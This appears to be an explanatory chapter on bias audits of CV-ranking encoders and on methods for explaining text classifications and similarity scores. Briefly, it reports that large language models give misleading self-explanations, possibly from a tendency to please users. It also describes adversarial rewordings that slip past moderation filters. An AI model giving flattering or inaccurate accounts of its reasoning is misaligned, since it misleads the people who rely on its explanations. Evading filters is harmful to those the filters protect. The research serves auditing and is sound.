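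Almost any edit would cause some of that turnover, because the CV in fifth place may be only slightly ahead of the sixth. Seshadri and colleagues therefore also made control edits: they swapped names within the same group, added ten small typing errors, and replaced line breaks with spaces. In some cases these edits disturbed the rankings about as much as the demographic ones. If a typing error moves an applicant below the cut-off as easily as a name does, the employer has to explain a different problem, which is that the order near the cut-off is partly arbitrary. Such a system may still discriminate, but the evidence has to come from the direction of the ranking changes, or from how far they exceed those caused by the control edits.

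### Comparing selection rates

The third test compares the share of each group that the system shortlists. Suppose 120 men and 80 women apply for the lighting job and the system shortlists 20 of them.

| | Applicants | Shortlisted | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 120 | 15 | 12.5% |
| Women | 80 | 5 | 6.25% |

The ratio of the two rates is 6.25 / 12.5 = 0.5. Under the four-fifths rule in US federal guidelines from 1978, a ratio below 0.8 makes a selection procedure suspect. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to set thresholds for its audit.

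But a ratio of 0.5 from one shortlist is weak evidence. If the system picked 20 of these 200 people at random, it would choose five women or fewer about 11% of the time. With ten times as many people in every cell, the ratio would still be 0.5, but the probability of a result at least that lopsided would fall below one in 100,000. Employers should therefore report the counts along with the ratio, and combine similar jobs if each has few applicants.

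The test doesn't hold qualifications constant either. Perhaps fewer of the women had the required licence. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026) avoid this problem by using invented CVs with unbiased suitability scores, so they can compare the fractions of the best-qualified women and the best-qualified men who reach the system's top 100. Employers seldom have such scores, because their records consist of past decisions that may have been biased.

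### The 2024 audit by Wilson and Caliskan

Researchers can hold qualifications constant by giving the same CVs different names, then compare selection rates. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) did this in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* with three encoders built on the language model Mistral-7B: E5-mistral-7b-instruct, GritLM-7B and SFR-Embedding-Mistral. They used 554 real CVs and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations, which gave more than three million comparisons. Before adding names, they confirmed that the cosine similarity between a CV and a job description was on average 0.0437 higher when both came from the same occupation.

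Wilson and Caliskan chose 20 first names for each of four groups: Black women, Black men, White women and White men. They put each name at the top of a CV with the surname Williams, which is about equally common among Black and White Americans. To reflect the make-up of the US population, they chose White names that were about 5.5 times as frequent in a large collection of text as the names of Black men. For each job description, they selected the 10% of CVs with the highest cosine similarity to it, then tested whether one group appeared significantly more often. Three encoders and nine occupations gave 27 tests per comparison.

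| Groups compared | Favoured the first | Favoured the second | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Men and women | 51.9% | 11.1% | 37.0% |
| White men and White women | 18.5% | 25.9% | 55.6% |
| White women and Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% | 26.0% |
| Black women and Black men | 66.7% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| White men and Black men | 100% | 0% | 0% |

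These are shares of tests, not of applicants, so the first row does not mean that a White applicant wins 85% of the time. The 8.6% and 6.3% are best read as approximate because they don't correspond to whole numbers of tests out of 27. Men did better than women overall, but when race and gender are combined, Black men did worst of all, losing to White men in every test and to Black women in two-thirds of them. This pattern isn't visible in the separate results for race and gender.

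Wilson and Caliskan then repeated the race comparison with White names that were only as frequent in the text collection as the Black ones. The result reversed, with the encoders favouring Black names in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. How common a name is in text therefore seems to account for much of the original gap. This explanation may not help applicants, since the first set of names is closer to what an employer would receive, but a developer who assumed that the encoder was responding to race alone might try to fix the wrong thing. Another limitation is that the tests use only 40 names per race and repeat them in all 27 tests, so a few unusual names could affect many results.

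### Audits of newer encoders

Later audits agree that signs of race or gender can affect rankings, but they disagree about which groups benefit. Seshadri and colleagues pooled copies of their CVs with different names and looked at the top 10% for each job advert. White women were most often the largest group with Cohere's encoder, while with Mistral's, White men were the largest group in 72.73% of cases and White women in 5.19%.

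The broadest recent test is by the freelance platform Malt. Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring*, tested 11 encoders on 4,019 invented freelancer profiles in five languages. For 669 of the profiles, they generated a twin that differed only in grammatical gender, such as pronouns and the masculine or feminine form of a job title. When the queries were longer project descriptions, a profile and its twin differed in rank by less than half a place on average in English, and not at all in Dutch. In French, Spanish and German, the average difference ranged from 80 to 525 places, depending on the encoder.

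Most of those shifts happened far below the ranks a recruiter would look at, so Jouanneau and colleagues also examined the top ten. They counted how often both twins reached it when at least one did. In French, this happened 83% of the time with the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 Embedding but only 20% with the older E5 (base), which almost always favoured the masculine twin. Arctic Embed v2, the encoder that was best at finding suitable profiles for these descriptions, showed little preference for either gender, but its ranks still moved by more than 100 places on average in all three languages.

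The English result doesn't contradict the earlier audits, because the English twins differed only in a few pronouns and the study did not vary names. The profiles are also synthetic and cover white-collar technology work, so an employer hiring lighting technicians in France would have to run its own test.

Yashwant and colleagues audited bias from a company's point of view, using five jobs and 100 invented candidates. They added nine kinds of detail to the candidates' CVs, covering sex, age, place of residence, language and disability. They included unsuitable candidates to check whether an added detail would wrongly promote any of them. Average scores and shortlists stayed within tolerance for every kind of detail, but rank changes and ranking quality gave borderline results that did not show up in the average scores. One of these results was for the neutral CVs, which had nothing added.

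Other researchers examine the embeddings themselves, which is quicker but provides less evidence about outcomes. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports strong gender associations in how Gemma and Qwen3 encoders represent job adverts. In *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, Yadav (2026) warns that such work can overstate statistical significance. An early version of Yadav's analysis compared two encoders on up to 290 million pairs of biographies and found a difference of 0.0046 in average cosine overwhelmingly significant. But the pairs came from only a few thousand biographies, and the test had counted each one thousands of times. Yadav also stresses that the study did not measure rankings, so it cannot show that anyone would lose a place.

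### From a disparity to one person's result

Outsiders can run all these tests if they can submit CVs and see the scores, as Privacy International did through free trials. Applicants usually can't, because they submit once and don't see the score. They depend on tests by the employer or the software company, which may keep the results private, as Workday has so far been able to do in court.

Even a well-run test may leave the applicant's question unresolved. With a selection-rate ratio of 0.5, one particular woman might still have missed the shortlist under any name. Swapping the name on her CV would help to settle that. If the swap moved her from 60th to 15th, and the control changes barely moved her, she would have strong evidence that she missed an interview because of her name. She still would not know whether the encoder had responded to her gender, her apparent race or the rarity of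 her name.

If the swap changed nothing, that would show only that the name had no effect. Encoders can also pick up gender from the rest of a CV, and the swap would have left a membership of a women's engineering society in both versions. She also wouldn't know why she came 60th unless someone tested which parts of her text lowered the score.

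## Explaining a classification by words, altered texts and training examples

It is easiest to tell which parts of a text affected its score when a system takes one text and outputs one label, as a moderation filter does. Suppose someone posts "I'll kill you at chess tonight". The filter outputs a 0.9 probability that the post is a threat, and the platform removes it. An encoder in the filter turns the post into an embedding, and a classifier computes the probability from it.

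Madsen and colleagues order post-hoc methods by how abstract their explanations are and how much access to the model they need. The least abstract methods identify single words, and the most abstract produce a sentence. The access needed ranges from the outputs alone, through training data and gradients, to every weight in the network. Both orders are approximate. The table lists the main kinds of local explanation, starting with the least abstract.

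| Explanation | What a person learns | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Word attribution | Which words raised or lowered the score | Outputs alone, or gradients |
| Adversarial text | Which harmless rewording breaks the filter | Outputs and a paraphrasing model, or gradients |
| Influential training examples | Which past posts shaped this result | Training data and gradients |
| Counterfactual text | What change would have produced another label | Outputs and something to write the changes |
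| Written explanation | A reason in plain language | Often only the text and its label |

Most of the techniques in these rows are older than the survey, which dates from 2021. Some are still in everyday use. For example, *Interpreto* (2025), a software library for explaining current text models, offers a word attribution method from 2016. Large language models have mainly changed the techniques in the last two rows.

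### Gradients

A gradient measures how steeply the output responds to a small change in the input. Words can't change by small amounts, so the method uses changes in the token vectors that enter the encoder. Write F for the filter's output and xᵢ for the i-th number in those vectors. The slope ∂F/∂xᵢ is positive if raising xᵢ slightly would raise the output. One backward pass through the network yields every slope, so the method takes little compute, though it requires access to the model's weights.

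Each token has hundreds of slopes, which the developer has to combine into one number per word. A common choice is the length of the vector of slopes, but a length is never negative, so it can't separate words that counted towards the label from words that counted against it. Multiplying each slope by its coordinate and adding the products keeps the sign. That sum is a dot product, so it also avoids the rotation problem that affects single dimensions.

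Gradients fail as explanations where the model's output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so x gets no credit for raising the output. When a filter's threat probability is close to 1, its output can be flat in the same way, and the gradient may then give little credit to the words that raised the probability.

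### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan's remedy is to add up the slopes along a route instead of reading them only at the end. The route starts from a baseline x′, an input meant to contain no information, and runs in a straight line to the real input x. The credit for the i-th number is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

where α is the fraction of the route covered. In the example above, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the route and 0 for the second. The integral is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives x a credit of 1, which is the full change in the output.

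The credits always add up to the change in output. Let g(α) be the output at fraction α of the route. By the chain rule,

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∂F/∂xᵢ.

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′), on the left and the sum of all the credits on the right. If the filter outputs 0.1 for the baseline and 0.9 for the chess post, the words' credits add up to exactly 0.8. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the true difference, and they advise developers to check this each time.

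For text, they recommend a baseline of all-zero vectors. No real post corresponds to it, but they argue that training tends to leave unimportant words with short vectors, so zero stands for "unimportant". A two-input example in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows how the choice of baseline changes the credit each input gets. The output is x₁ × x₂, and both inputs equal 1. From the baseline (0, 0), each input gets a credit of ½. From the baseline (1, 0), the second input gets all the credit. Both results are correct, but the first explains why the output differs from that of an empty input, and the second explains why it differs from that of an input that already contains the first feature.

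Sundararajan and colleagues used the method on a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for. "How many" received high credit for predicting a number, as it should. But the name "charles" also triggered predictions of a yes/no question, an accidental association that a developer needs to discover. According to Madsen and colleagues, later tests on text found that the method's faithfulness depends on the task.

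### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, needs no gradients. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed learning how a classifier behaves around one text by damaging the text many times. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out what the standard software does:

1. It picks a random number of the text's distinct words and deletes that many at random. If a word occurs twice, both copies go.
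2. It runs the classifier on what is left and records the output. By default it makes 5,000 damaged texts.
3. It gives each damaged text a weight, exp(−(1 − √(1 − s))² / 2ν²), where s is the share of distinct words deleted and ν, the bandwidth, is 0.25 by default.
4. It fits a linear model that predicts the output from which words are present, counting the heavily weighted texts most. The coefficients of this small model are the attribution.

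Under the default setting, a text missing a tenth of its words has a weight of 0.98, one missing half has 0.50, and one missing nine-tenths has 0.02. The linear model therefore mostly describes what happens when a text loses a few words.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that told newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of messages not used in training, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The accuracy figure did not show that the classifier would have failed on messages from other sources.

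LIME's explanations can depend on the bandwidth, which Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose. In one of their experiments, the word "came" counted against the label at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and in its favour above 0.2. They proved that LIME gives sensible answers for linear models and simple decision trees, but the proof covers classifiers that read word counts, so it doesn't guarantee the same for an encoder. Results can also differ from run to run because the deletions are random. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) attributes LIME's continued popularity despite this instability to its speed and its ability to work with any model.

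Random deletion also produces texts that nobody would write. "I'll you chess" is unlike anything in the filter's training data, so its score may be a poor guide to how the filter treats real posts. Short texts also have too few possible damaged versions, as Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples*. The chess post has six words, so it has only 63 damaged versions, however many thousands of samples LIME draws. Cai and colleagues instead generate whole new sentences close to the original, guided by nearby texts with the opposite label. Their first version used a neural network to write the sentences, but the explanations depended heavily on that network, which is itself opaque. Their second version edits texts step by step using local word patterns.

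Anchors, a method from the same researchers as LIME, produces a simpler output. It lists a few words that nearly always keep the label the same, however the rest of the text changes. For the chess post, the list might be "kill" and "you".

### Shapley values

The economist Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 how to divide a team's winnings among its members. The same method can explain a classification by treating the words as the members and the filter's output as the winnings. Words are added one at a time, starting from none, and each addition can change the output. A word's Shapley value is the average change from adding it, taken over all possible orders.

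Suppose that, with the other words in the chess post left in place, the filter outputs 0.2 with neither "kill" nor "you", 0.5 with "kill" alone, 0.3 with "you" alone and 0.9 with both.

| Order of arrival | Change from "kill" | Change from "you" |
|---|---|---|
| "kill", then "you" | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| "you", then "kill" | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.25 |

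The two values, 0.45 and 0.25, add up to 0.7, the difference between 0.9 and 0.2. But on their own the words add only 0.3 and 0.1. The remaining 0.3 appears only when both words are present, and the Shapley value splits it equally between them. A reader who sees only these values can't tell that nearly half of the total comes from the combination. Sarpong and Commey describe extensions that report these joint effects separately.

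For d words the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where S runs over every group of words that leaves out word i, |S| is the number of words in the group, and v(S) is the output when only the words in S are present. The fraction is the probability that exactly the words in S arrive before word i in a random order.

This is the only formula for which the values add up to the whole change, two interchangeable words get the same value, a word that never changes the output gets zero, and the values for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their values. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the method SHAP on this result and showed that several earlier methods, including LIME, belong to the same family. Sarpong and Commey stress that the formula gives unique values only once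 someone has decided what it means for a word to be absent. Deleting "kill", replacing it with a blank marker and replacing it with a typical word can all give different outputs, and so different Shapley values.

Exact calculation requires the output for all 2ᵈ groups of words. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features, far fewer than the words in a typical CV. Software therefore samples random orders, or fits a weighted linear model much as LIME does, with weights that would give the exact Shapley values if the fit used every group. Another option is to credit phrases or paragraphs instead of words. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets users define these units themselves, because testing single words is slow in long texts and misses meanings that span several words. In its user study, people judged the resulting explanations more useful than those of two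 automatic methods.

### Disagreement between attribution methods

Two sound methods can disagree about the same output. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, with a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input because it is the smaller one along the path from the baseline to the actual inputs. Shapley values give each input half the credit because neither raises the output alone. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one result "somewhat subjective". Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

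Some of the disagreement comes from biases in the methods. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained two encoders, BERT and the newer ModernBERT, on meaningless sequences of 20 tokens with random labels. No token or position carried any information, so the top-ranked token should have been equally likely to fall anywhere. With ModernBERT and sequences of full stops and commas, plain gradients were strongly biased towards the start of the sequence. The top-ranked tokens from integrated gradients were spread more evenly, but were more often full stops than commas. The method whose explanations differed most from the others was also the most biased. If a platform's tool highlights the first word of every removed post, the cause may be a bias in the tool rather than the way the filter classifies posts.

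An applicant or poster who receives one attribution won't know that another method would have ranked the words differently. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist so that anyone who reports an attribution also states them.

### What attribution leaves out

All these methods relate the input words to the system's output without examining the embedding in between. An advantage is that LIME and Shapley values rerun the whole encoder after each deletion, so they include how removing a word changes the encoding of all the others, which the per-token shares of a pooled embedding do not.

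However, an attribution shows which words influenced the classification, not how the encoder interpreted them. Sundararajan and colleagues even require a good method to give identical attributions for two networks that produce the same output for every input, however differently they calculate it. A credit of 0.45 for "kill" is equally consistent with a filter that took the sentence as a threat to a person, one that lumps together all posts with violent words, or one that learned from moderators who removed anything resembling "kill you". Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not explained the network's logic or the interactions between inputs.

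The two-word calculation gives a little more information because it includes the outputs for all four combinations, which show that the words affect the result jointly. But someone has to test the filter on different words with a known meaning to learn whether it responds to threats or to vocabulary.

### Counterfactual texts

A counterfactual text is a version of a text changed just enough to receive a different output. If "I'll beat you at chess tonight" scores 0.1, the poster learns that one word determined the classification. The explanation doesn't require knowing how the filter works, and anyone with access to the filter's outputs can check it.

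Early methods searched for such texts with small language models. According to Madsen and colleagues, MiCE uses gradients to find the most important words, blanks them out, and has a language model fill the gaps to suit the opposite label. It repeats this until the classifier's label changes. Polyjuice generates many variants without using the classifier, then keeps those that most change the classifier's output. Madsen and colleagues doubt that Polyjuice's explanations are faithful, because the classifier only filters the variants.

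Current work mostly asks a large language model to write the changes. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, use this to measure the effect of a whole concept, such as the service in a restaurant review, which no single word carries. The language model rewrites text x so that the concept changes while related concepts stay fixed, and the effect on classifier f is

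f(rewritten x) − f(x).

Averaging this over many texts gives a global explanation. The name swaps in bias audits work the same way, but rewriting can also test qualities such as tone or seniority. Gat and colleagues mention hiring, where an auditor may want to know whether gender affects a model more than experience does. They prove that suitable counterfactuals make it possible to rank such effects correctly, and that any method relying only on observed data can get the order wrong. The proof assumes a correct map of which concepts influence which. The language model may also make unintended changes, such as lengthening a CV while making it sound more senior. Writing a new text for each case is slow, so Gat and colleagues also trained a system to find a suitable existing text, which is up to 1,000 times faster.

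It is hard to guarantee that a text has been minimally changed. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) calls a counterfactual "weak" if it has a different label than the original input, and "strong" if, in addition, no closer input has a different label. Practical algorithms don't solve the problem of finding strong counterfactuals. An employer that tells an applicant "you would have needed two more years of experience" may therefore have overlooked that one more year would have been enough.

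Turning a counterfactual into prose also risks adding reasons that don't reflect how the classifier works. *Enhancing XAI Narratives through Multi-Narrative Refinement and Knowledge Distillation* (2025) has language models write an account of what changed between two cases. It instructs them to list the changes, which anyone can verify, and then to assess each one, "leveraging dataset knowledge to justify its impact". These justifications come from the language model rather than the classifier, so they could be merely plausible even when the list of changes is faithful.

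### Adversarial texts

Madsen and colleagues use the word "counterfactual" only for changes that alter the correct label as well as the output. If a person would still give the altered text the same label, they call it an adversarial example. The pair "kill" and "beat" fits that second definition, because the chess post is harmless in both versions. The filter treats the two versions differently in error, since the platform didn't intend to distinguish between them. People searching for adversarial examples usually work in the other direction, starting with a text that the classifier gets right and looking for a rewording that it gets wrong, even though the correct label hasn't changed.

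HotFlip, one of the two methods in their survey, uses gradients to estimate how much the model's error would grow if one token replaced another. For token v at position t and a replacement u, the estimate is

∂L/∂x(t, u) − ∂L/∂x(t, v),

where L is the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, and x(t, u) marks the presence of token u at position t. One backward pass gives the estimate for every possible swap, which saves running the model on each. To keep the meaning intact, HotFlip allows only replacements whose word vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the original. The other method, SEA, needs no gradients: it generates paraphrases with a separate model and keeps close ones that change the label. In an invented example from the survey, swapping "best" for "finest" in a favourable film review cuts the probability of a positive label from 0.91 to 0.30.

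An adversarial text is easy to verify, since it only has to keep the original's meaning and change the output. It shows that the model can fail but doesn't explain why the model gave a particular result. The search also favors whichever changes fool the model most easily, and these may not be the most important ones. Madsen and colleagues note that it may turn up a swap of "unpredictable" for "unforeseeable" when it would have been more important to learn that changing a women's chess club to a men's one also flips the label. HotFlip's word-by-word search can also miss combinations of changes, such as a double negative. For a moderation filter, a collection of successful rewordings would show people how to get abuse past it.

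### Influential training examples

Instead of looking at the words, one can ask which training examples led to the result. The oldest approach, influence functions, estimates how the model's error on a text would change if training example k had been missing:

change in error ≈ (1/n) ∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(xₖ).

Here n is the number of training examples, ∇L lists how the error on a text changes with each of the model's weights, and H describes how the training error curves around the final weights. The formula is reliable when that error forms a single bowl, which is not generally true of a neural network. It also takes a lot of computation and can be numerically unstable. TracIn, a later method, avoids H by comparing ∇L for the two texts in copies of the model saved at several points during training, but the developer must have kept those copies.

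For a linear classifier on a fixed encoder there is an exact answer. Suppose the platform trained the weights w by minimising the average loss plus λ‖w‖², a penalty on large weights. At the minimum, the weights are a sum of the training embeddings cₖ, and the score of a new post with embedding c is

w · c = Σₖ αₖ (cₖ · c), with αₖ = (yₖ − pₖ) / (2λn),

apart from the constant b. Here yₖ is 1 if moderators labelled training post k a threat and 0 if not, and pₖ is the classifier's own probability for it. Each training post pushes the score towards its label. It pushes harder if its embedding has a large dot product with the new one, and if the classifier fits it badly. A labelled threat with p = 0.6 and a dot product of 0.8 contributes 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 (before division by 2λn), while a harmless post with p = 0.5 and a dot product of 0.6 contributes −0.5 × 0.6 = −0.30. Madsen and colleagues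 describe a version of this formula for the last layer of a neural network, under the name representer point selection.

If the largest contributions for the chess post come from threats such as "I'll kill you tonight", and no training post uses "kill" about games, the platform knows to add posts that do. These methods are also good at finding wrongly labelled examples, which is how they have usually been tested. In a BERT experiment described in the survey, accuracy fell more after retraining without the most influential tenth of the training data than after retraining without a random tenth.

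The exact formula covers only the classifier's own training data. It doesn't explain why the encoder placed the chess post near real threats, and a platform that bought the encoder usually has no access to the texts it was trained on. The platform also can't simply show the poster the most influential examples, because other people wrote them.

### Written explanations

Plain-language explanations are the easiest to read but also the easiest to fake. CAGE, an early method in the survey, trained a language model on people's written explanations for quiz answers. Given a question and the answer another model had chosen, it then wrote a reason for that answer. It wrote nearly the same reasons when it wasn't given the answer, so it had learned how people justify answers rather than what the other model did.

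Large language models now often do the classifying and can explain their own labels. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) doubts that these self-explanations are faithful, because they are unlikely to come from introspection and because a model that tends to give answers that please its user may produce a coherent but misleading reason. It also argues that existing tests of faithfulness are poorly suited to self-explanations, partly because a model's answers vary from one run to the next.

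Even so, self-explanations carry some information. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to classify cases such as heart patients and employees who might resign. Other models then predicted how each would classify a similar case, with and without seeing its explanation. The explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the prediction errors, but between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the answer wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men.

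In predictions of income, the misleading explanations did not disproportionately conceal the use of protected characteristics. Changes in sex, race or age made a misleading explanation no more likely, while a change in education made it about 1.4 times as likely. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly have difficulty describing how they use the factors that matter most to the task.

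A model can also explain itself by rewriting the text until its own label changes, which is easier to check. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested this on ten open models with film reviews and pairs of sentences. Each model classified a text, edited it to obtain the other label, and then classified the result. Larger models succeeded more often, by about 12 percentage points for each doubling in size. Asking a model to state its reasons before editing made the edits smaller and closer to the words that people had marked as important, but the label changed less often, so the explanations reflected the model less well. *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?* (2025) reverses the order by having the model name the three most important words in a review, then letting it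 revise its choice after seeing a counterfactual.

Other researchers train models directly to give faithful explanations. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) inserts a detail into a text and checks whether the model's decision changes. It then rewards the model for mentioning the detail if it changed the decision, and for leaving it out if it didn't. This would be useful to a job applicant, who needs an explanation that includes the factors that affected the decision and leaves out the rest.

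None of this transfers directly to the moderation filter, because an encoder with a linear classifier can't generate text. A platform that wants a written explanation has to use a separate language model, which, like CAGE, receives only the text and the label. Mayne and colleagues compared models' self-explanations with explanations by other models that had given the same answer. The other models' explanations helped less with prediction, even when those models were stronger. For an embedding-based decision, then, it is safer to use a language model only to propose altered texts, which the platform runs through the real filter, and to put the measured results into words.

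### Matching the explanation to the reader

The most useful explanation for the poster is a counterfactual text that the platform has tested. "With 'beat' instead of 'kill', your post would have stayed up" is short and checkable, and it gives grounds for an appeal because both versions mean the same thing. People also tend to find explanations that compare two cases easier to understand, according to research that Madsen and colleagues cite. A list of word credits is less useful because the poster still has to guess which change would have helped. The platform has a legitimate reason to limit how many tested alternatives it gives any one person, because someone making a real threat could use them to get it past the classifier.

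An auditor needs to find patterns across many posts, and can do so by measuring the average effects of changing a concept, which requires access only to the model's outputs. Attributions are riskier evidence. Madsen and colleagues report that a developer can build a model that behaves well on the artificial texts LIME and SHAP produce and badly on real ones. Realistic rewrites are probably harder to distinguish from real posts, which would make this kind of cheating harder. If a company submits attributions, the auditor should ask which baseline was used, how absent words were handled and what at least one other method found.

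Developers have the most access to the model and can work with the least readable methods. Gradients and integrated gradients over thousands of posts can reveal a stray trigger such as "charles", adversarial texts show where the filter fails, and influential examples point to the training data that need correcting. A wrong lead does less harm to a developer, who loses an afternoon, than to a poster, who may drop a good appeal.

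Some of this also applies to the applicant with the lighting networks. While the advert stays the same, the cosine is a single score that depends only on the CV, so the company can delete words from the CV and recompute it. If deleting "lighting" lowers the score, the word counted in the applicant's favour. This doesn't show which words of the advert "lighting" matched. For that, the company needs a method that credits pairs of words, one from each text.

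## Explaining why two texts were scored as similar

A moderation filter scores one text at a time, but the score of a CV against an advert is a product of two embeddings, so the effect of a word in one text depends on the other text. "Lighting" raises the applicant's score for the street lighting job but might not raise it for a payroll job. An explanation therefore has to attribute the score to pairs of words, one from each text.

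The survey by Opitz and colleagues covers three families of methods. Pair attribution attributes an existing encoder's similarity score to pairs of words. Set matching compares many token vectors instead of one embedding per text. The third family divides the embedding into blocks and trains each to represent a named aspect of meaning.

### Credit for pairs of words

Write x for the numbers in the CV's token vectors, y for those in the advert's, and eₖ for the k-th coordinate of an embedding. The score is the dot product s = Σₖ eₖ(x) eₖ(y). An ordinary gradient measures how s responds to a small change in one text. A pair method also needs to know how that response depends on the other text, which is a second derivative:

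∂²s / ∂xᵢ∂yⱼ = Σₖ (∂eₖ(x)/∂xᵢ) (∂eₖ(y)/∂yⱼ).

The encoder processes the two texts separately, so the result is a product of slopes from the CV and slopes from the advert. A text's Jacobian is the full table of its slopes, with one entry for each pair of embedding coordinate and input number.

Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, turn these slopes into credits that add up to the score. They extend integrated gradients, which follows a route from an empty baseline to the real text. Their method averages each text's Jacobian along its route, giving the integrated Jacobians J(x) and J(y). With baselines r and r′, the credit for a pair of input numbers is

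Aᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) [ Σₖ Jₖᵢ(x) Jₖⱼ(y) ] (yⱼ − r′ⱼ).

Each token is represented by hundreds of numbers, so the method adds up the credits for each pair of CV and advert tokens. These sums form a table with a row for each CV token and a column for each advert token.

The chain rule explains the total. For each coordinate k, the sum of (xᵢ − rᵢ) Jₖᵢ(x) over i is eₖ(x) − eₖ(r). Doing the same for the advert, multiplying the two and adding over k gives

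Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ = [e(x) − e(r)] · [e(y) − e(r′)].

If the baselines have an embedding of zero, this is exactly the score. The table also avoids the rotation problem, because a rotation multiplies both Jacobians by the same matrix and cancels out of their product.

No ordinary text has an embedding of zero, so the exact version of the method has to change the encoder. Möller and colleagues subtract the embedding of a row of blank filler tokens from every embedding. They also replace the cosine with the dot product, since a zero vector has no angle, and then fine-tune the encoder. On sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, the cosine of their best adjusted encoder had a rank correlation of 0.859 with the ratings, compared with 0.876 without the changes. But the credits add up to the dot product, and the adjusted encoder's dot product had a correlation of only 0.826.

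An employer could use the exact version only if it also ranked applicants with the adjusted encoder. Otherwise it would be explaining a system it hadn't used for the decision. An approximate version works on unmodified encoders, and *Similar, but why?* (Opitz, Michail and colleagues, 2026) includes it in the software toolkit XPlainSim. In this version the baseline terms don't vanish, so the credits add up only roughly to the score. The employer can measure the difference between the credits' sum and the score for each pair of texts, and should report it.

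The number of steps along the route also affects accuracy. When Möller and colleagues credited the token vectors in the ninth layer of a 12-layer encoder, they needed 50 steps to reduce the average error to 0.005. For the seventh layer, they needed 1,000 steps to reach an error of 0.002, and the results for earlier layers had not settled after 2,500. Crediting vectors late in the network therefore takes much less computation. But by then each vector also contains information from the surrounding text, so some of the credit for "lighting" belongs to other words.

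### BiLRP and the cost of a table

BiLRP, the method of *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020), needs no baseline. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes an output back through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron divides its amount among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed. BiLRP does this for every embedding coordinate in both texts, then multiplies the shares:

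credit(i, j) = Σₖ LRPᵢ(eₖ(x)) × LRPⱼ(eₖ(y)).

Suppose one coordinate is 0.6 for the CV, of which "lighting" contributes 0.5, and 0.8 for the advert, of which "street" contributes 0.7. For that coordinate, the word pair "lighting" and "street" gets a credit of 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. The pair's total credit is the sum of these products over all coordinates.

In *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, Vasileiou and Eberle (2024) adapted BiLRP to current encoders and tested it on a task with a known answer. They trained a model to count the nouns that two sentences share, so only pairs of identical nouns should receive credit. BiLRP's tables had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 with the correct ones, compared with 0.62 for raw second derivatives and 0.67 for comparing the token vectors. Counting shared nouns is much simpler than matching CVs, where nobody has a correct table to compare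 with.

Both methods need one backward pass per embedding dimension for each text. With 768 dimensions, each pair takes 1,536 passes, which took Vasileiou and Eberle about two minutes on an older graphics card. Integrated Jacobians repeat those passes at every step of the route. The company can reuse each text's half of the calculation, so it needs to process the advert only once for all 200 CVs.

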